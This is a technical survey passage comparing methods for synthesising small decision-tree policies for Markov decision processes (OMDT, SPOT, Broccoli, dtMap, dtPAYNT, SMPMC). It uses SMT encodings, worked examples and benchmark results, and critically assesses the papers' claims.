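Xiong and colleagues write that the variant with the head start consistently outperforms the others, but it beat OMDT on five of the nine MDPs, matched it on one and did worse on three. They also report gains as percentages, which can mislead when the starting value is close to zero. The 506% gain on the small csma model is a rise of 0.0024 on a scale where optimal play scores 1. The rise of 0.59 on FireWire is a real improvement. Plain SPOT did better at depth 4, where it beat OMDT on seven of the nine MDPs and reached 0.637 on FireWire without a head start.

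In their abstract, Xiong and colleagues describe SPOT as an order of magnitude faster than existing approaches. The measured speed-ups are much larger, but they are for solving a single round. On FireWire, Gurobi needed 11,528 seconds for one round, and SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores. On the large csma model, Gurobi had not finished after 14,800 seconds, while SPOT took 43. On tic-tac-toe and the tiger game, neither finished in time. These runs show that SPOT's search is far better at solving a round, but not how much sooner SPOT reaches a tree as good as OMDT's.

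These experiments compared SPOT only with OMDT, not with dtPAYNT. Both papers use a csma model with about 7,960 states. dtPAYNT came within 1% of the optimum on its version, whereas no SPOT tree of depth 3 or 4 scored above 0.0002. However, the two versions have different numbers of actions, and dtPAYNT could use deeper trees and the fallback action, so these results are only weak evidence of how the methods compare.

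Xiong and colleagues also explain one of their trees, which steers a tiger chasing an antelope on a 5 × 5 grid. In open areas, the tree moves the tiger towards the middle of the grid, based on whether the tiger's own height is at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They write that the tiger moves up when it is below its prey and down when it is above, but a test on a single variable cannot compare the two animals' heights.

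### Searching without a model

OMDT and SPOT both need all the transition probabilities. Many physical systems have only a simulator, whose equations may contain trigonometric functions that do not fit into a linear program. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents Broccoli, a program that looks for the best tree by running candidates on the simulator. Broccoli treats the system as a black box, but the system has to be deterministic, so that the same tree always produces the same run from the same starting state. The aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible or, for tasks such as balancing a pole, to keep going for as long as possible.

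In principle, Broccoli goes through all trees up to a given size. It fills the nodes one after another and tries the thresholds for each variable in increasing order. This is feasible because a run often shows that the next few thresholds would change nothing, so Broccoli can skip them.

Suppose the tree has one test, s ≥ 1, with action a₁ if the answer is yes and a₂ if it is no. During the run, the smallest value of s that passes the test is 2.3. Changing the test to s ≥ 2 would give every state in this run the same answer. Because the system is deterministic, the run would be the same, so Broccoli can skip s ≥ 2 and go straight to s ≥ 3.

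In a larger tree, each inner node stores the smallest value that has passed its current test in any run since the search chose that test. These runs cover every way to fill the later nodes, except those the search ruled out. The next threshold has to be larger than the stored value, because a smaller one would only repeat earlier runs. If no state has passed the test, the search can also skip all higher thresholds for that variable. In a tree of depth 2 with ten possible tests and four actions, skipping one threshold at the root removes 10² · 4⁴ = 25,600 trees. The only extra work is storing and updating one number per node.

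Broccoli also abandons a run as soon as it can no longer beat the best one so far. If the best tree reaches the goal in 50 steps, a candidate that has not reached it after 49 is rejected. Stopping early also helps Broccoli skip thresholds, since a shorter run contains fewer states that could pass a test. The search goes from small trees to large ones and replaces the best tree only if a new one is strictly better, so the result is also the smallest tree with that performance.

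Demirović and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems with two actions each. The table shows results averaged over ten runs, using trees of depth 2 and one starting state.

| Problem | Trees without skipping | Trees with skipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2.2 million | 49,000 | 3.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Mountain car | 518,000 | 20,000 | 4.7 s | 0.2 s |
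| Pendulum | 845,000 | 126,000 | 13.8 s | 3.2 s |

When given 100 starting states, Broccoli searches for the tree with the best worst-case run. The search took only two to eight times as long as with a single starting state, because one bad run is enough to reject a tree.

The search still grows exponentially with the number of tests. For mountain car at depth 3, going from 5 thresholds per variable to 20 raised the time from 6 seconds to 446. But cart-pole took 1,420 seconds with 10 thresholds and only 10 seconds with 15, because the finer grid contained a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum 10,000 steps, and the search could stop when it found one. Demirović and colleagues did not compare Broccoli with other methods, arguing that none solves the same problem.

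The optimality guarantee holds only within limits that the user sets. First, the tree is optimal only among trees whose thresholds lie on the chosen grid. In a finite MDP, a finite list of thresholds covers every possible split, but for a continuous variable a better threshold may lie between two grid points. Second, the guarantee covers only the listed starting states. A tree that is optimal from 100 random starting states may fail from another, and the search provides no bound on how badly. Third, the guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps, so a pole that stays up for 10,000 steps may fall afterwards.

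The method depends on deterministic transitions. If transitions were random, a second run of the same tree could visit a state with s = 1.5, where the tests s ≥ 1 and s ≥ 2 give different answers, and one run would no longer be enough to determine a tree's value. Demirović and colleagues leave stochastic systems to future work.

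## Testing whether a policy fits a small tree, 2025

OMDT's solver handles tree shapes and probabilities together, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues separate them. A model checker uses the probabilities to compute a policy, and an SMT solver then checks whether a tree of a given shape can represent that policy. The SMT formula contains states and actions but no probabilities or rewards.

dtControl solves this problem, called policy mapping, greedily, so it may return a large tree even when a much smaller one exists. If an SMT solver finishes, it either finds a tree of a given shape that fits the policy or proves that none exists.

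### A tree with open labels

The method starts from a tree template, which is a binary tree with a fixed shape and open labels. The labels are integer unknowns:

- D_n is the number of the variable that inner node n tests.
- B_n is the threshold at node n, so the test is "variable D_n ≤ B_n".
- A_ℓ is the action in leaf ℓ.

A full tree of depth k has 3 · 2^k − 2 unknowns, which is 10 for depth 2 and 766 for depth 8. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, every node had a separate threshold for each variable, which added unknowns without making any new trees possible.

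Let n₀, n₁, …, n_{k−1} be the inner nodes on the path to leaf ℓ. A state s reaches ℓ if it turns the right way at each of them:

sel(s, ℓ) = ⋀_i ⋀_j ( D_{n_i} = j → s(v_j) ⋈_i B_{n_i} ).

The symbol ⋀ means that all the conditions must hold, and s(v_j) is the known value of variable j in state s. The comparison ⋈_i is ≤ if the path goes left at node n_i and > if it goes right. For example, if a state has x = 3 and y = 1 and its path goes left at the root, the root's threshold must be at least 3 for a test on x or at least 1 for a test on y. If the path then goes right at a node n, the threshold at n must be below 3 for a test on x or below 1 for a test on y.

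A second formula requires the tree to take action α in state s:

act(s, α) = ⋀_ℓ ( sel(s, ℓ) → A_ℓ = α ).

Once all tests are fixed, each state reaches exactly one leaf, so only one of these implications restricts an action. If the policy takes the fallback action in s, the leaf may name either that action or any action that s does not offer. The complete formula for a policy σ is

pol(F, σ) = dom(F) ∧ ⋀_s act(s, σ(s)).

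dom(F) limits each unknown to a set of allowed values. For a plain mapping problem, the set contains every value that makes sense, but the same formula also works for a smaller family of trees. Z3 searches for integers that satisfy the formula, and any solution directly describes a tree.

As an example, take three states, x = 1, 2 and 3, in which the policy goes right, up and right. A template of depth 1 has one test, x ≤ B, and two leaves with actions A_L and A_R. There is only one variable, so D needs no choice. The formula consists of six conditions:

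| State | Condition for the left leaf | Condition for the right leaf |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 ≤ B → A_L = right | 1 > B → A_R = right |
| x = 2 | 2 ≤ B → A_L = up | 2 > B → A_R = up |
| x = 3 | 3 ≤ B → A_L = right | 3 > B → A_R = right |

If B is 2 or more, states 1 and 2 both go left. If B is 1 or less, states 2 and 3 both go right. In either case one leaf would need two actions, so no tree of depth 1 fits this policy.

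### Which states are in conflict

When a formula has no solution, Z3 can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that contradict each other. In the example, four of the six conditions form a core: those for state 1 in the left leaf, state 2 in each leaf, and state 3 in the right leaf. Any three of these four have a solution. Andriushchenko and colleagues call a state critical if it appears in a core. All three states are critical here, and any two of them would fit in a tree of depth 1.

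A core also lists the unknowns whose allowed values contribute to the contradiction. If B may only be 1, states 2 and 3 must share the right leaf, and their two conditions for that leaf form a core by themselves. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, cores with two such conditions are not uncommon, even for models with thousands of states. Cores this small arise when the allowed values force two states with different actions into one leaf.

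The same formula can have many cores. Suppose a policy's actions in states 1 to 5 are right, up, right, up and right. No tree of depth 1 can produce the actions for states 1, 2 and 3, or those for states 3, 4 and 5. If the robot starts at x = 1 and seldom gets past x = 3, the first conflict matters more for the policy's value. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the choice of core greatly affects how fast their search for good trees runs.

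They therefore number the states in breadth-first order, by how many steps each is from the initial state. They add the states' conditions in this order until the formula has no solution, and take the core from the conditions added so far. In the five-state example, the formula has no solution once the third state's conditions are added, so the critical states are 1, 2 and 3. Of the orders they tried, this one worked most reliably.

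The idea of focusing on states where the right action matters comes from Brázdil and colleagues, who estimated each state's importance by simulation. Breadth-first order takes less computation but is cruder, because it counts steps and ignores probabilities. For example, it places a state that the process enters after one step with one-in-a-million probability before a state that the process always enters after two steps.

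### Two trees that differ in one unknown

A core shows which states are in conflict, but not which label of the tree to reconsider. To find one, Andriushchenko and colleagues use a technique they call harmonisation. It looks for two trees from the template that differ in exactly one unknown, such that in each critical state at least one of the two takes the policy's action.

In the example with three states, these two trees harmonise:

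| State | Policy | x ≤ 1 then right, else up | x ≤ 1 then right, else right |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | right | right | right |
| x = 2 | up | up | right |
| x = 3 | right | up | right |

The first tree is wrong only in state 3 and the second only in state 2. They differ in A_R, the action of the right leaf, so A_R is the disputed unknown. To match the policy, A_R would have to be "up" for one state and "right" for another. In dtPAYNT, the disputed unknown determines how the search divides a family of trees.

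The solver finds such a pair with a second formula. Every unknown x_i gets a copy x′_i, and an additional integer h gives the number of the disputed unknown. The copies must agree everywhere else:

⋀_i ( h ≠ i → x_i = x′_i ).

For each critical state s, the formula also requires

act(s, σ(s)) ∨ act′(s, σ(s)),

where act′ is the same condition written with the copies.

The pair is not always unique. The trees "x ≤ 1 then right, else up" and "x ≤ 3 then right, else up" also harmonise, because the first tree is correct in states 1 and 2, and the second goes right everywhere. For this pair, the disputed unknown is the threshold. The definition gives no rule for choosing between the two pairs.

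The formula in the first version was weaker because it checked each combination of state and leaf separately. One tree could satisfy a state's condition for the left leaf while the other satisfied its condition for the right leaf. In the example, the formula would allow two trees that go right everywhere, one with threshold 1 and one with threshold 3. State 2 does not reach the left leaf of the first tree or the right leaf of the second, so both of its conditions count as satisfied, although neither tree goes up in that state. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the stricter definition in their conference slides, which requires that in each critical state, one of the two trees takes the correct action. The weaker formula could slow the search but not make it incorrect, because the pair of trees only guides the search.

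Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that a harmonising pair is not guaranteed to exist, but in their experiments the solver practically always found one because of how they choose the core. The formula had a solution until they added the last state, so some tree agrees with the policy on all the earlier states. In this tree, changing the action of the leaf that the last state reaches to the one the policy takes there gives a second tree that harmonises with the first. The construction fails only if the allowed values rule out this action in this leaf, which can happen once the search has narrowed the family.

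### The mapping results of the first version

The first version of the paper presented mapping as a separate method called dtMap. The program tries deeper and deeper templates until one fits, then deletes nodes that no state reaches and merges neighbouring leaves with the same action.

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran dtMap on optimal policies that Storm had computed for 22 models, with a limit of 20 minutes per policy. dtMap found the shallowest tree for 16 of them, 14 within 20 seconds. dtControl needed less than two seconds for each model. The table shows some of the results, with tree size measured in inner nodes.

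| Model | States | dtMap depth | dtMap nodes | dtMap time | dtControl depth | dtControl nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 8 | 67 | 43 s | 8 | 41 |
| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 7 | 35 | 3 s | 7 | 12 |
| Frozenlake 12 × 12 | 144 | 7 | 70 | 4 s | 12 | 73 |
| Resource gathering | 3,291 | 3 | 7 | under 1 s | 16 | 248 |
| Dining philosophers | 3,192 | 6 | 41 | 12 s | 16 | 946 |
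| Consensus protocol | 6,160 | 5 | 22 | 14 s | 9 | 51 |
| Israeli–Jalfon protocol | 1,023 | over 7 | none | timeout | 10 | 645 |
| csma | 7,958 | over 5 | none | timeout | 9 | 54 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | over 5 | none | timeout | 14 | 1,170 |

In the introduction, Andriushchenko and colleagues say that the method finds trees up to depth 8 for MDPs with up to 6,000 states, but these two figures come from different models. The trees of depth 8 were for two models with 256 states each. The tree for the consensus protocol, the largest model that dtMap solved, has depth 5.

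Depth is a greater obstacle than the number of states, because each extra level more than doubles the size of the formula and adds unknowns, while doubling the number of states only doubles its size. The formula has one condition for each pair of state and leaf, and each condition compares every variable at every node on the path to that leaf. For the consensus protocol, which has five variables, the formula has about 5 million comparisons at depth 5. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than half as many states but 27 variables, and its formula has about 25 million comparisons at depth 6, where dtMap ran out of time.

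Even when the solver times out, its results still bound the smallest possible depth. For the Israeli–Jalfon protocol, the solver proved that no tree of depth 7 fits Storm's policy, and dtControl found a tree of depth 10, so the smallest possible depth is 8, 9 or 10. For csma, it is between 6 and 9.

On the 16 models that dtMap solved, its trees were never deeper than dtControl's. They had fewer nodes on ten models, the same number on one and more on five. For the system administrator's tree network, both trees have depth 7, but dtMap's has 35 inner nodes and dtControl's has 12. A template of depth 7 has room for 127 inner nodes, and the formula does not favour solutions that use fewer. Heck and colleagues later fixed the number of nodes instead of the depth, using an encoding modelled on one from 2018 for learning trees from data.

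Better search may explain only part of dtMap's large advantage in some cases, such as 41 nodes against 946 for the philosophers. In later experiments, the group deleted the states that the policy never reaches and then ran dtControl, and this made some of dtControl's trees five to ten times smaller. The first version does not mention this step, so dtControl may have used many of its nodes on such states.

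### Exact answers for an arbitrary policy

An exact answer applies only to the policy that the solver receives, and that policy may not fit a small tree. For example, when Volk and colleagues turned Storm's optimal policy for the orchard game into a decision tree, they got one with 15 layers, which they describe as "not particularly helpful". They attribute this to Storm breaking ties arbitrarily and to the tree's tests not suiting the game. A good rule is to pick from the fruit tree with the most fruit left, but a test such as "at most two apples" cannot compare the number of apples with the number of pears.

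According to Volk and colleagues, solving only one of these problems is not enough. They added tests for whether each kind of fruit is the most plentiful, and let PAYNT search for a suitable policy instead of fixing one in advance. Within a minute it found a small tree that picks one kind of fruit if it is the most plentiful and otherwise checks the next kind.

The published version of the paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which appeared later in 2025, shifted its focus from mapping to synthesis and dropped the dtMap experiments. In the slides for their talk, they list five contributions and mention mapping only as a subroutine of dtPAYNT and as the approach of competing tools. dtPAYNT calls the mapping solver repeatedly with policies computed for smaller and smaller families of trees, so the solver no longer depends on one arbitrary policy.

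## Searching families of trees by abstraction and refinement, 2025

dtPAYNT sorts the trees of one template into families. In a family, each unknown of the template has a set of values that it may still take. The first family contains every tree of the given shape, so each node may test any variable against any value that the variable has in some state, and each leaf may name any action. Once every unknown has only one value left, the family is a single tree.

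Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate the search with their slippery maze. No tree of depth 2 can represent the maze's best policy, so the search can split the trees into two families: those that go up in the initial state and those that go right. For each family, it removes the other actions from the initial state and solves the smaller MDP. If the best policy of that MDP is no better than a tree already found, the search can discard the whole family. The actual program works the same way, but it splits families on the unknowns of the template instead of the action in a particular state.

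### The loop

The program keeps the families that it still has to examine on a stack. It starts with the family of all trees and repeats these steps until the stack is empty:

1. Take a family F from the stack and build its MDP, M(F). This has the same states as the original MDP, but a state s keeps an action α only if at least one tree in F takes α in s.
2. Compute an optimal policy σ for M(F) and its value V(σ).
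3. If V(σ) is no better than the value of the best tree found so far, discard F.
4. Otherwise, check whether some tree in F represents σ. If so, store this tree as the best so far and discard the rest of F.
5. If no tree in F represents σ, use harmonisation to find a disputed unknown and two trees that differ only in its value. Compute the values of both trees, and store the better one if it beats the best so far.
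6. Divide the allowed values of the disputed unknown between two new families, so that the two trees end up in different ones. Put both families on the stack.

Storm does the calculations in steps 2 and 5, and Z3 handles the queries about trees. Step 1 also uses Z3, to check for every state and action whether dom(F) ∧ act(s, α) has a solution. The rabin benchmark has 10,241 states and 17 actions, so step 1 takes about 174,000 small queries for one family.

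In step 4, the tree has to match σ only in the states that σ reaches before the goal. Its choices in other states don't affect the value, so the formula leaves those states out. In step 6, the program splits a set of thresholds, which is an interval, into two shorter intervals. If harmonisation fails, the program splits on some unknown from the unsatisfiable core. Computing the values of the two trees in step 5 is optional, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it helps only slightly.

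Like the merged MDP in the group's earlier work on families of Markov chains, M(F) bounds many candidates at once. If the bound is inconclusive for a sketch with holes, the hole to split can be found by checking which one the optimal policy fills in two ways. dtPAYNT needs the SMT solver to find an unknown worth splitting, because the policy only gives an action for each state, and many different trees, or none, may produce those actions.

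### Why the loop finds the best tree

Take any tree T in F. In every state, M(F) keeps the action that T takes, because T itself is a tree that takes it. The policy of T is therefore also a policy for M(F), and an optimal policy for M(F) is at least as good:

V(σ) ≥ V(T) for every tree T in F.

The loop discards trees only in steps 3 and 4. In step 3, V(σ) is at most the value of the stored tree, so no tree in F can beat the stored tree. In step 4, the newly stored tree has value V(σ), so no tree in F can beat it either. The loop therefore discards an optimal tree only if the program has already stored an equally good one.

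The loop also terminates, because the first family is finite (a finite MDP gives finitely many thresholds to try) and every split produces two smaller families. In the worst case, splitting continues down to single trees. If F contains one tree, M(F) has one action per state and σ is that tree's policy, so step 3 or step 4 removes the family. When the stack is empty, the stored tree is the best one that fits the template.

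The argument holds however the program splits a family, as long as both parts are smaller than the whole. Harmonisation affects the running time but not the guarantee.

This loop is deductive, since it rules out a whole family of trees when a computed bound shows that no member can be good enough. Unlike CEGIS, it does not use probabilistic counterexamples, though Andriushchenko and colleagues list adding them as future work. The unsatisfiable cores serve a similar purpose, but they contain no probabilities and can only show why a policy does not fit a tree, not that a tree performs badly. Heck and colleagues distinguish guess-and-check methods, which include CEGIS, from branch and bound. By that distinction, dtPAYNT and the solver behind OMDT both use branch and bound.

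### One split of the three-state example

In the example with three states, the policy goes right, up and right, and no tree with a single test x ≤ B can represent it. To run the loop on this example, suppose the robot passes through x = 1, 2 and 3 in order and then reaches the goal. The policy's action always takes it to the next state. The other action does so with probability 0.5 in the first state, 0.6 in the second and 0.9 in the third, and otherwise the robot fails. Ignoring the fallback action, there are three possible thresholds and two possible actions for each of the two leaves, which makes 12 trees.

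The first family allows every action in every state, so its bound is 1. The policy does not fit, so harmonisation returns the two trees from before. "If x ≤ 1 then right, else up" is wrong only in the third state and has value 0.9. "If x ≤ 1 then right, else right" is wrong only in the second state and has value 0.6. The program stores the first tree and splits on A_R, the action of the right leaf.

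After this split, the policy right, up, right is still available in the half with A_R = up, and the bound is still 1. The right leaf can no longer send the robot right in the third state, but the left leaf can, as in the tree "if x ≤ 3 then right, else up". The half also contains "if x ≤ 1 then right, else up", which goes up in the second state. M(F) treats each state separately, so it keeps both actions even though they come from different trees.

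The other half, with A_R = right, has the same problem. It still allows going up in the second state, with B = 2 and A_L = up, and going right in the first state, with A_L = right. Both halves therefore return the policy that the split was meant to exclude. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a split cannot always exclude such a policy.

The table shows one way in which the search can continue.

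| Family | Trees | Bound | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trees | 12 | 1 | split on A_R |
| A_R = up | 6 | 1 | split on B |
| A_R = up, B = 1 or 2 | 4 | 0.9 | discarded |
| A_R = up, B = 3 | 2 | 1 | split on A_L |
| A_R = up, B = 3, A_L = right | 1 | 0.6 | discarded |
| A_R = up, B = 3, A_L = up | 1 | 0.45 | discarded |
| A_R = right | 6 | 1 | split on A_L |
| A_R = right, A_L = right | 3 | 0.6 | discarded |
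| A_R = right, A_L = up | 3 | 0.5 | discarded |

The stored tree, with value 0.9, is optimal. The program had it after the first family and needed the other eight only to prove that it is optimal. Analyzing nine MDPs instead of 12 trees saves little work, but the third row shows where larger savings come from. When B is at most 2, the third state always belongs to the right leaf, so the policy must go up there, and a single bound removes four trees. In a larger template, such a bound can remove millions.

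### From shallow trees to deep ones

A good tree found early makes step 3 more effective, because more families fail to beat it. Good trees are easier to find among shallow ones, so dtPAYNT runs the loop for depth 0, then depth 1, and so on up to the user's chosen depth k. It keeps the best tree from each depth as the one to beat at the next.

If the total time is t, each depth below k gets at most t/(2k). For t = 20 minutes and k = 8, this is 75 seconds for each of the depths 0 to 7, which leaves at least ten minutes for depth 8. After 75 seconds, the program moves to the next depth, even if it has not examined all trees of the current one.

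dtPAYNT also uses the best tree of depth k − 1 to guide its search at depth k. Before searching the full family, it examines the trees that use the same tests as the shallower tree in their first k − 1 levels, leaving the last level of tests and all the leaves open. On the 10 × 10 grid, fixing the three tests of a good depth-2 tree reduces the number of depth-3 trees from 40 trillion to 18⁴ · 4⁸, or about 7 billion. If the best deep tree starts with different tests, the program can still find it, because the full family remains on the stack.

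### Against OMDT

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPAYNT with OMDT on 21 models at depths 1 to 8, for a total of 168 pairs of runs. Each run had one processor core and 20 minutes. Eleven models came from OMDT's own benchmarks and eight from a competition for probabilistic model checkers. The other two were mazes. The objective was always a discounted reward.

OMDT's program cannot handle missing actions, so the group added them to the competition models and made them behave like a random choice. Both tools could also choose the random action explicitly. These changes make the comparison fair, but they make the tasks harder and remove some of the advantage that dtPAYNT has on ordinary models.

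On the ten models with fewer than 3,000 state-action choices, dtPAYNT and OMDT found trees of similar value. OMDT's trees were slightly better on two of them, the 12 × 12 Frozenlake and one of the system administrator models. On the 11 larger models, which have up to 10,241 states and about 174,000 choices, OMDT was not better at any depth. It did about as well as dtPAYNT only on the inventory model and, for shallow trees, on FireWire. On the models called resource, pnueli and csma, dtPAYNT came within 1% of the optimum, while OMDT hardly improved on the best single-leaf tree.

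The values of dtPAYNT's trees mostly rose with the depth limit, while OMDT had even more difficulty producing good trees at greater depths, as it had earlier on tic-tac-toe. Where the two tools found trees of similar value, dtPAYNT was usually faster.

The time limit is shorter than the two hours that Vos and Verwer gave OMDT, so OMDT might do better with more time. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the limit based on preliminary experiments and the results in the OMDT paper. The public *Artifact supplement for "Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis"* (2025) contains the software, the models and the original log files, so others can repeat the comparison with a different limit.

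### Against dtControl

dtControl again took less than two seconds per model to copy an optimal policy. dtPAYNT had 20 minutes for each depth and was free to choose a different policy. The table shows some of the results, with sizes in inner nodes.

| Model | Normalised value of dtPAYNT's tree | Size compared with dtControl's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1 | 16 times smaller |
| Rabin | 1 | 2 times smaller |
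| Consensus protocol | above 0.93 | 38 times smaller |
| maze-7 | 0.76 | 25 times smaller |
| System administrator, tree network | 1 | larger |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1 | larger |

On six further models, dtPAYNT's trees scored above 0.9 and were three to five times smaller on average. The consensus tree has only 10 inner nodes, so dtControl's must have had about 380. The size difference depends on the setup. In the mapping experiments of the paper's first version, dtControl needed only 51 inner nodes for a consensus model of practically the same size, and a 10-node tree would be five times smaller than that. The published version used a discounted reward and added the missing actions, which probably led to a different and more complicated policy.

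A tree of depth 8 was not enough to get near the optimum on maze-7, a model with 2,039 states and nine variables. The same was true of the 12 × 12 Frozenlake and the second system administrator model. The maze-7 tree is 25 times smaller, which makes it easier to read, but it loses about a quarter of the advantage that optimal play has over random play.

For the tree network and tic-tac-toe, dtPAYNT found optimal trees that were larger than dtControl's. Its loop searches for the best value at a given depth, regardless of the number of nodes. It then tidies the tree as dtMap does, but doesn't search for a smaller tree of equal value. Heck and colleagues point out that both dtPAYNT and OMDT minimise only depth. If the number of rules matters, it is therefore worth running dtControl as well, which takes two seconds.

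### Models with up to a million states

In a third experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues scaled up some of the competition models without changing the available actions, and ran dtPAYNT for depths 0 to 4. The third column of the table gives the number of states left for dtControl after they removed unreached states and states with only one action.

| Model | States | States left for dtControl | dtControl, inner nodes | dtPAYNT, inner nodes | dtPAYNT, value | dtPAYNT, time |
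|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij-20 | 1 million | 624,000 | 393,000 | 0 | 1 | 547 s |
| pnueli-zuck-5 | 308,000 | 2,395 | 1,258 | 0 | 1 | 103 s |
| firewire-f-36 | 212,000 | 376 | 12 | 14 | 1 | 531 s |
| pacman-30 | 853,000 | 673 | 144 | 6 | 0.76 | 1,360 s |
| firewire-t-3-600 | 1.1 million | 1,147 | 12 | 8 | 0.85 | 3,135 s |

Small trees can suffice for such large models for three reasons, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues:

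- The optimal policy may reach only a few states, so the tree has to get only those right.
- Many states may offer a single action, so there is nothing to decide.
- In many states, a random choice may be as good as any other.

The first two reasons explain why only 376 of the 212,000 states matter in firewire-f-36. They do not help much with ij-20, the Israeli–Jalfon protocol, where 624,000 states remain. The third reason is decisive there, because the protocol stabilises whatever the scheduler does. According to Kinská and colleagues, each process the scheduler picks passes its token to a random neighbour, where it merges with any token already there.

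The Pnueli–Zuck protocol is similar. Kinská and colleagues describe their single-leaf tree for it as one rule, which moves the first process from its state 1 to state 2. From there it reaches the required state with probability 1. They note that the optimal value is 1 in every reachable state. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the policies for these two models trivial, and present them as evidence that dtPAYNT moves towards simple policies where dtControl copies complicated ones. The two models are weak evidence that the search can handle a million states when the decisions matter.

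The other three rows are a better test, and the results are mixed. dtPAYNT's Pac-Man tree is 24 times smaller than dtControl's but reaches a normalised value of only 0.76. On the first FireWire model, dtPAYNT's optimal tree is shallower than dtControl's but has two more inner nodes. On the second, its tree has four fewer nodes than dtControl's, but the normalised value is 0.15 lower. There is little reason to prefer this smaller tree, since dtControl's is optimal, has only 12 inner nodes and took one second to compute.

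The last two times in the table also exceed 20 minutes, the paper's stated limit for all experiments. The paper does not explain why, but the limit may have applied to each depth separately.

### Why most runs end without a proof

In most of the 168 comparisons, both tools ran until the time limit. dtPAYNT had usually found its best tree long before then, but had not ruled out all the other trees.

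The proof's speed depends mainly on whether the best tree achieves V*, the value of an optimal policy for the original MDP. No family's bound exceeds V*, so once the program has stored a tree with that value, step 3 immediately discards every remaining family. In the three-state example, the program would have stopped at once if a tree with value 1 had existed. The proof is slowest when the depth limit keeps the best tree's value below V*, because the program then has to split every family whose bound lies between that tree's value and V*.

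The number of trees also grows too quickly for the program to make up for weak bounds. The 12 × 12 Frozenlake has 22 useful tests and five actions, including the random one, which gives more than 10⁵⁰⁰ trees of depth 8 by the formula for full trees. The program can handle that many only if its bounds remove enormous families early. But the bounds stay loose while most tests are open, and the optimal policy remains available after one split after another. Each split requires another round of model checking and SMT queries, which also become harder with depth.

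An unfinished search provides an upper bound in principle, because no tree can be better than the highest bound among the remaining families. This bound may be very loose. In the three-state example, it stays at 1 until the last split. Andriushchenko and colleagues report the values of the trees they found but no upper bounds, so for most runs a reader cannot tell how much better another tree of the same depth might be.

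Kinská and colleagues tested dtPAYNT independently in 2026, mostly on models with 40,000 to 500,000 states. With 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory, it solved 15 of 38 benchmarks. Many of the failed runs ran out of memory, but with 128 GB most of those timed out instead. Its trees were larger than those of dtControl 2+ε in nine of the 15 solved cases.

Kinská and colleagues also found that some of dtPAYNT's trees were provably not the smallest possible. They asked the developers, who recommended a different version of the program. It performed better but still returned some trees that were too large. Kinská and colleagues suspect an internal time limit or a bug. Two features of the published method could explain the large trees without a bug. First, it minimises depth, whereas Kinská and colleagues count nodes. Second, it searches each depth for a limited time before moving to the next, so it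 can miss a small tree and return a deeper one.

*Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (2025), by dtPAYNT's developers Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, addresses models that need deep trees by applying dtPAYNT to parts of a tree that dtControl has already built.

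## Counterexamples inside the solver and trees for many environments, 2025 to 2026

dtPAYNT divides trees into families and bounds each family separately. If the same bad combination of choices occurs in two families, dtPAYNT has to discover it twice. In November 2025, Heck and colleagues published SMPMC, a tool that records a bad combination once and excludes it from the rest of the search. SMPMC also limits the number of nodes in a tree, where dtPAYNT limits the depth, and it can search for one policy that works in several versions of a model.

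### Conflicts from unfinished policies

SMPMC connects the SMT solver Z3 to the model checker Storm. Z3 searches for a policy by fixing the policy's unknowns one after another. It handles logical constraints itself, such as "the robot takes the same action in these two states". Heck and colleagues added a predicate called viable, which is true of a policy if its value is at least a threshold ν. Storm evaluates this predicate for Z3.

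Suppose Z3 has fixed some of the unknowns, and let η be the set of all policies that agree with these choices. Storm builds the MDP M(η), as dtPAYNT does for a family of trees, and computes its best value. If

V^max(M(η)) < ν,

every policy in η misses the threshold. The choices made so far are then a conflict. Z3 adds a condition to its formula that forbids this combination, takes back some of its choices and continues.

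CEGIS also collects conflicts, but only from complete policies. In the loading-dock example, it has to propose both route A and a speed before it can extract the conflict "route = A". If Z3 fixes the route first, Storm can reject route A before a speed is chosen, because the slippery patches alone are enough to exceed the limit.

A conflict may still contain choices that had nothing to do with the failure. Heck and colleagues illustrate how to remove them using the example of a beetle on a 3 × 3 grid. The beetle starts in the bottom left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, and a fountain in the middle sprays it in a random direction. The tiles come in four colours. The beetle must move in the same direction on all tiles of one colour, and in different directions on blue and yellow tiles. A policy therefore has four unknowns, one direction for each colour, and the constraints allow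 4 · 4 · 4 · 3 = 192 policies.

Suppose Z3 has chosen north on yellow, south on red and west on blue. The beetle goes north from its yellow starting tile to a blue one, where it walks west into the wall forever. The best value is 0 whatever it does on green, so the three choices form a conflict that covers four policies. The beetle never reaches a red tile, so SMPMC drops the choice for red. The remaining conflict, "north on yellow and west on blue", excludes 16 policies.

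In general, SMPMC finds the states that are reachable in M(η) and drops every unknown that does not affect the actions in those states. This is quick but does not always give the smallest conflict. If Z3 fixes speed 1 at the loading dock before it tries route A, the conflict includes the speed, because the robot can reach the yard and the ramp and the speed affects both. The conflict then excludes one filling instead of four.

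Storm's calculations take most of the running time, so SMPMC stores the results in case it needs them again. It also reports no conflicts until Z3 has reached its first complete policy, since that policy is sometimes good enough.

### Environments as counterexamples

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which of several models is the right one, and the policy has to work in all of them. Heck and colleagues describe the possible environments with a second set of unknowns. The search may choose x₁, …, x_n, which determine the policy, but it has no control over y₁, …, y_m, which determine the environment. The question is whether this formula is true:

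∃ x₁ … x_n ∀ y₁ … y_m : τ(x, y) → viable(x, y).

It asks for a policy that reaches the threshold in every possible environment. The constraint τ states which environments are possible and what form the policy must have, for example that it must fit a tree of a given size. Since the policy cannot observe the environment, it has to take the same action in a given state in all of them. (Read literally, the formula is also true for a policy that violates τ in every environment, so the appendix of the paper adds the condition that τ holds in at least one.)

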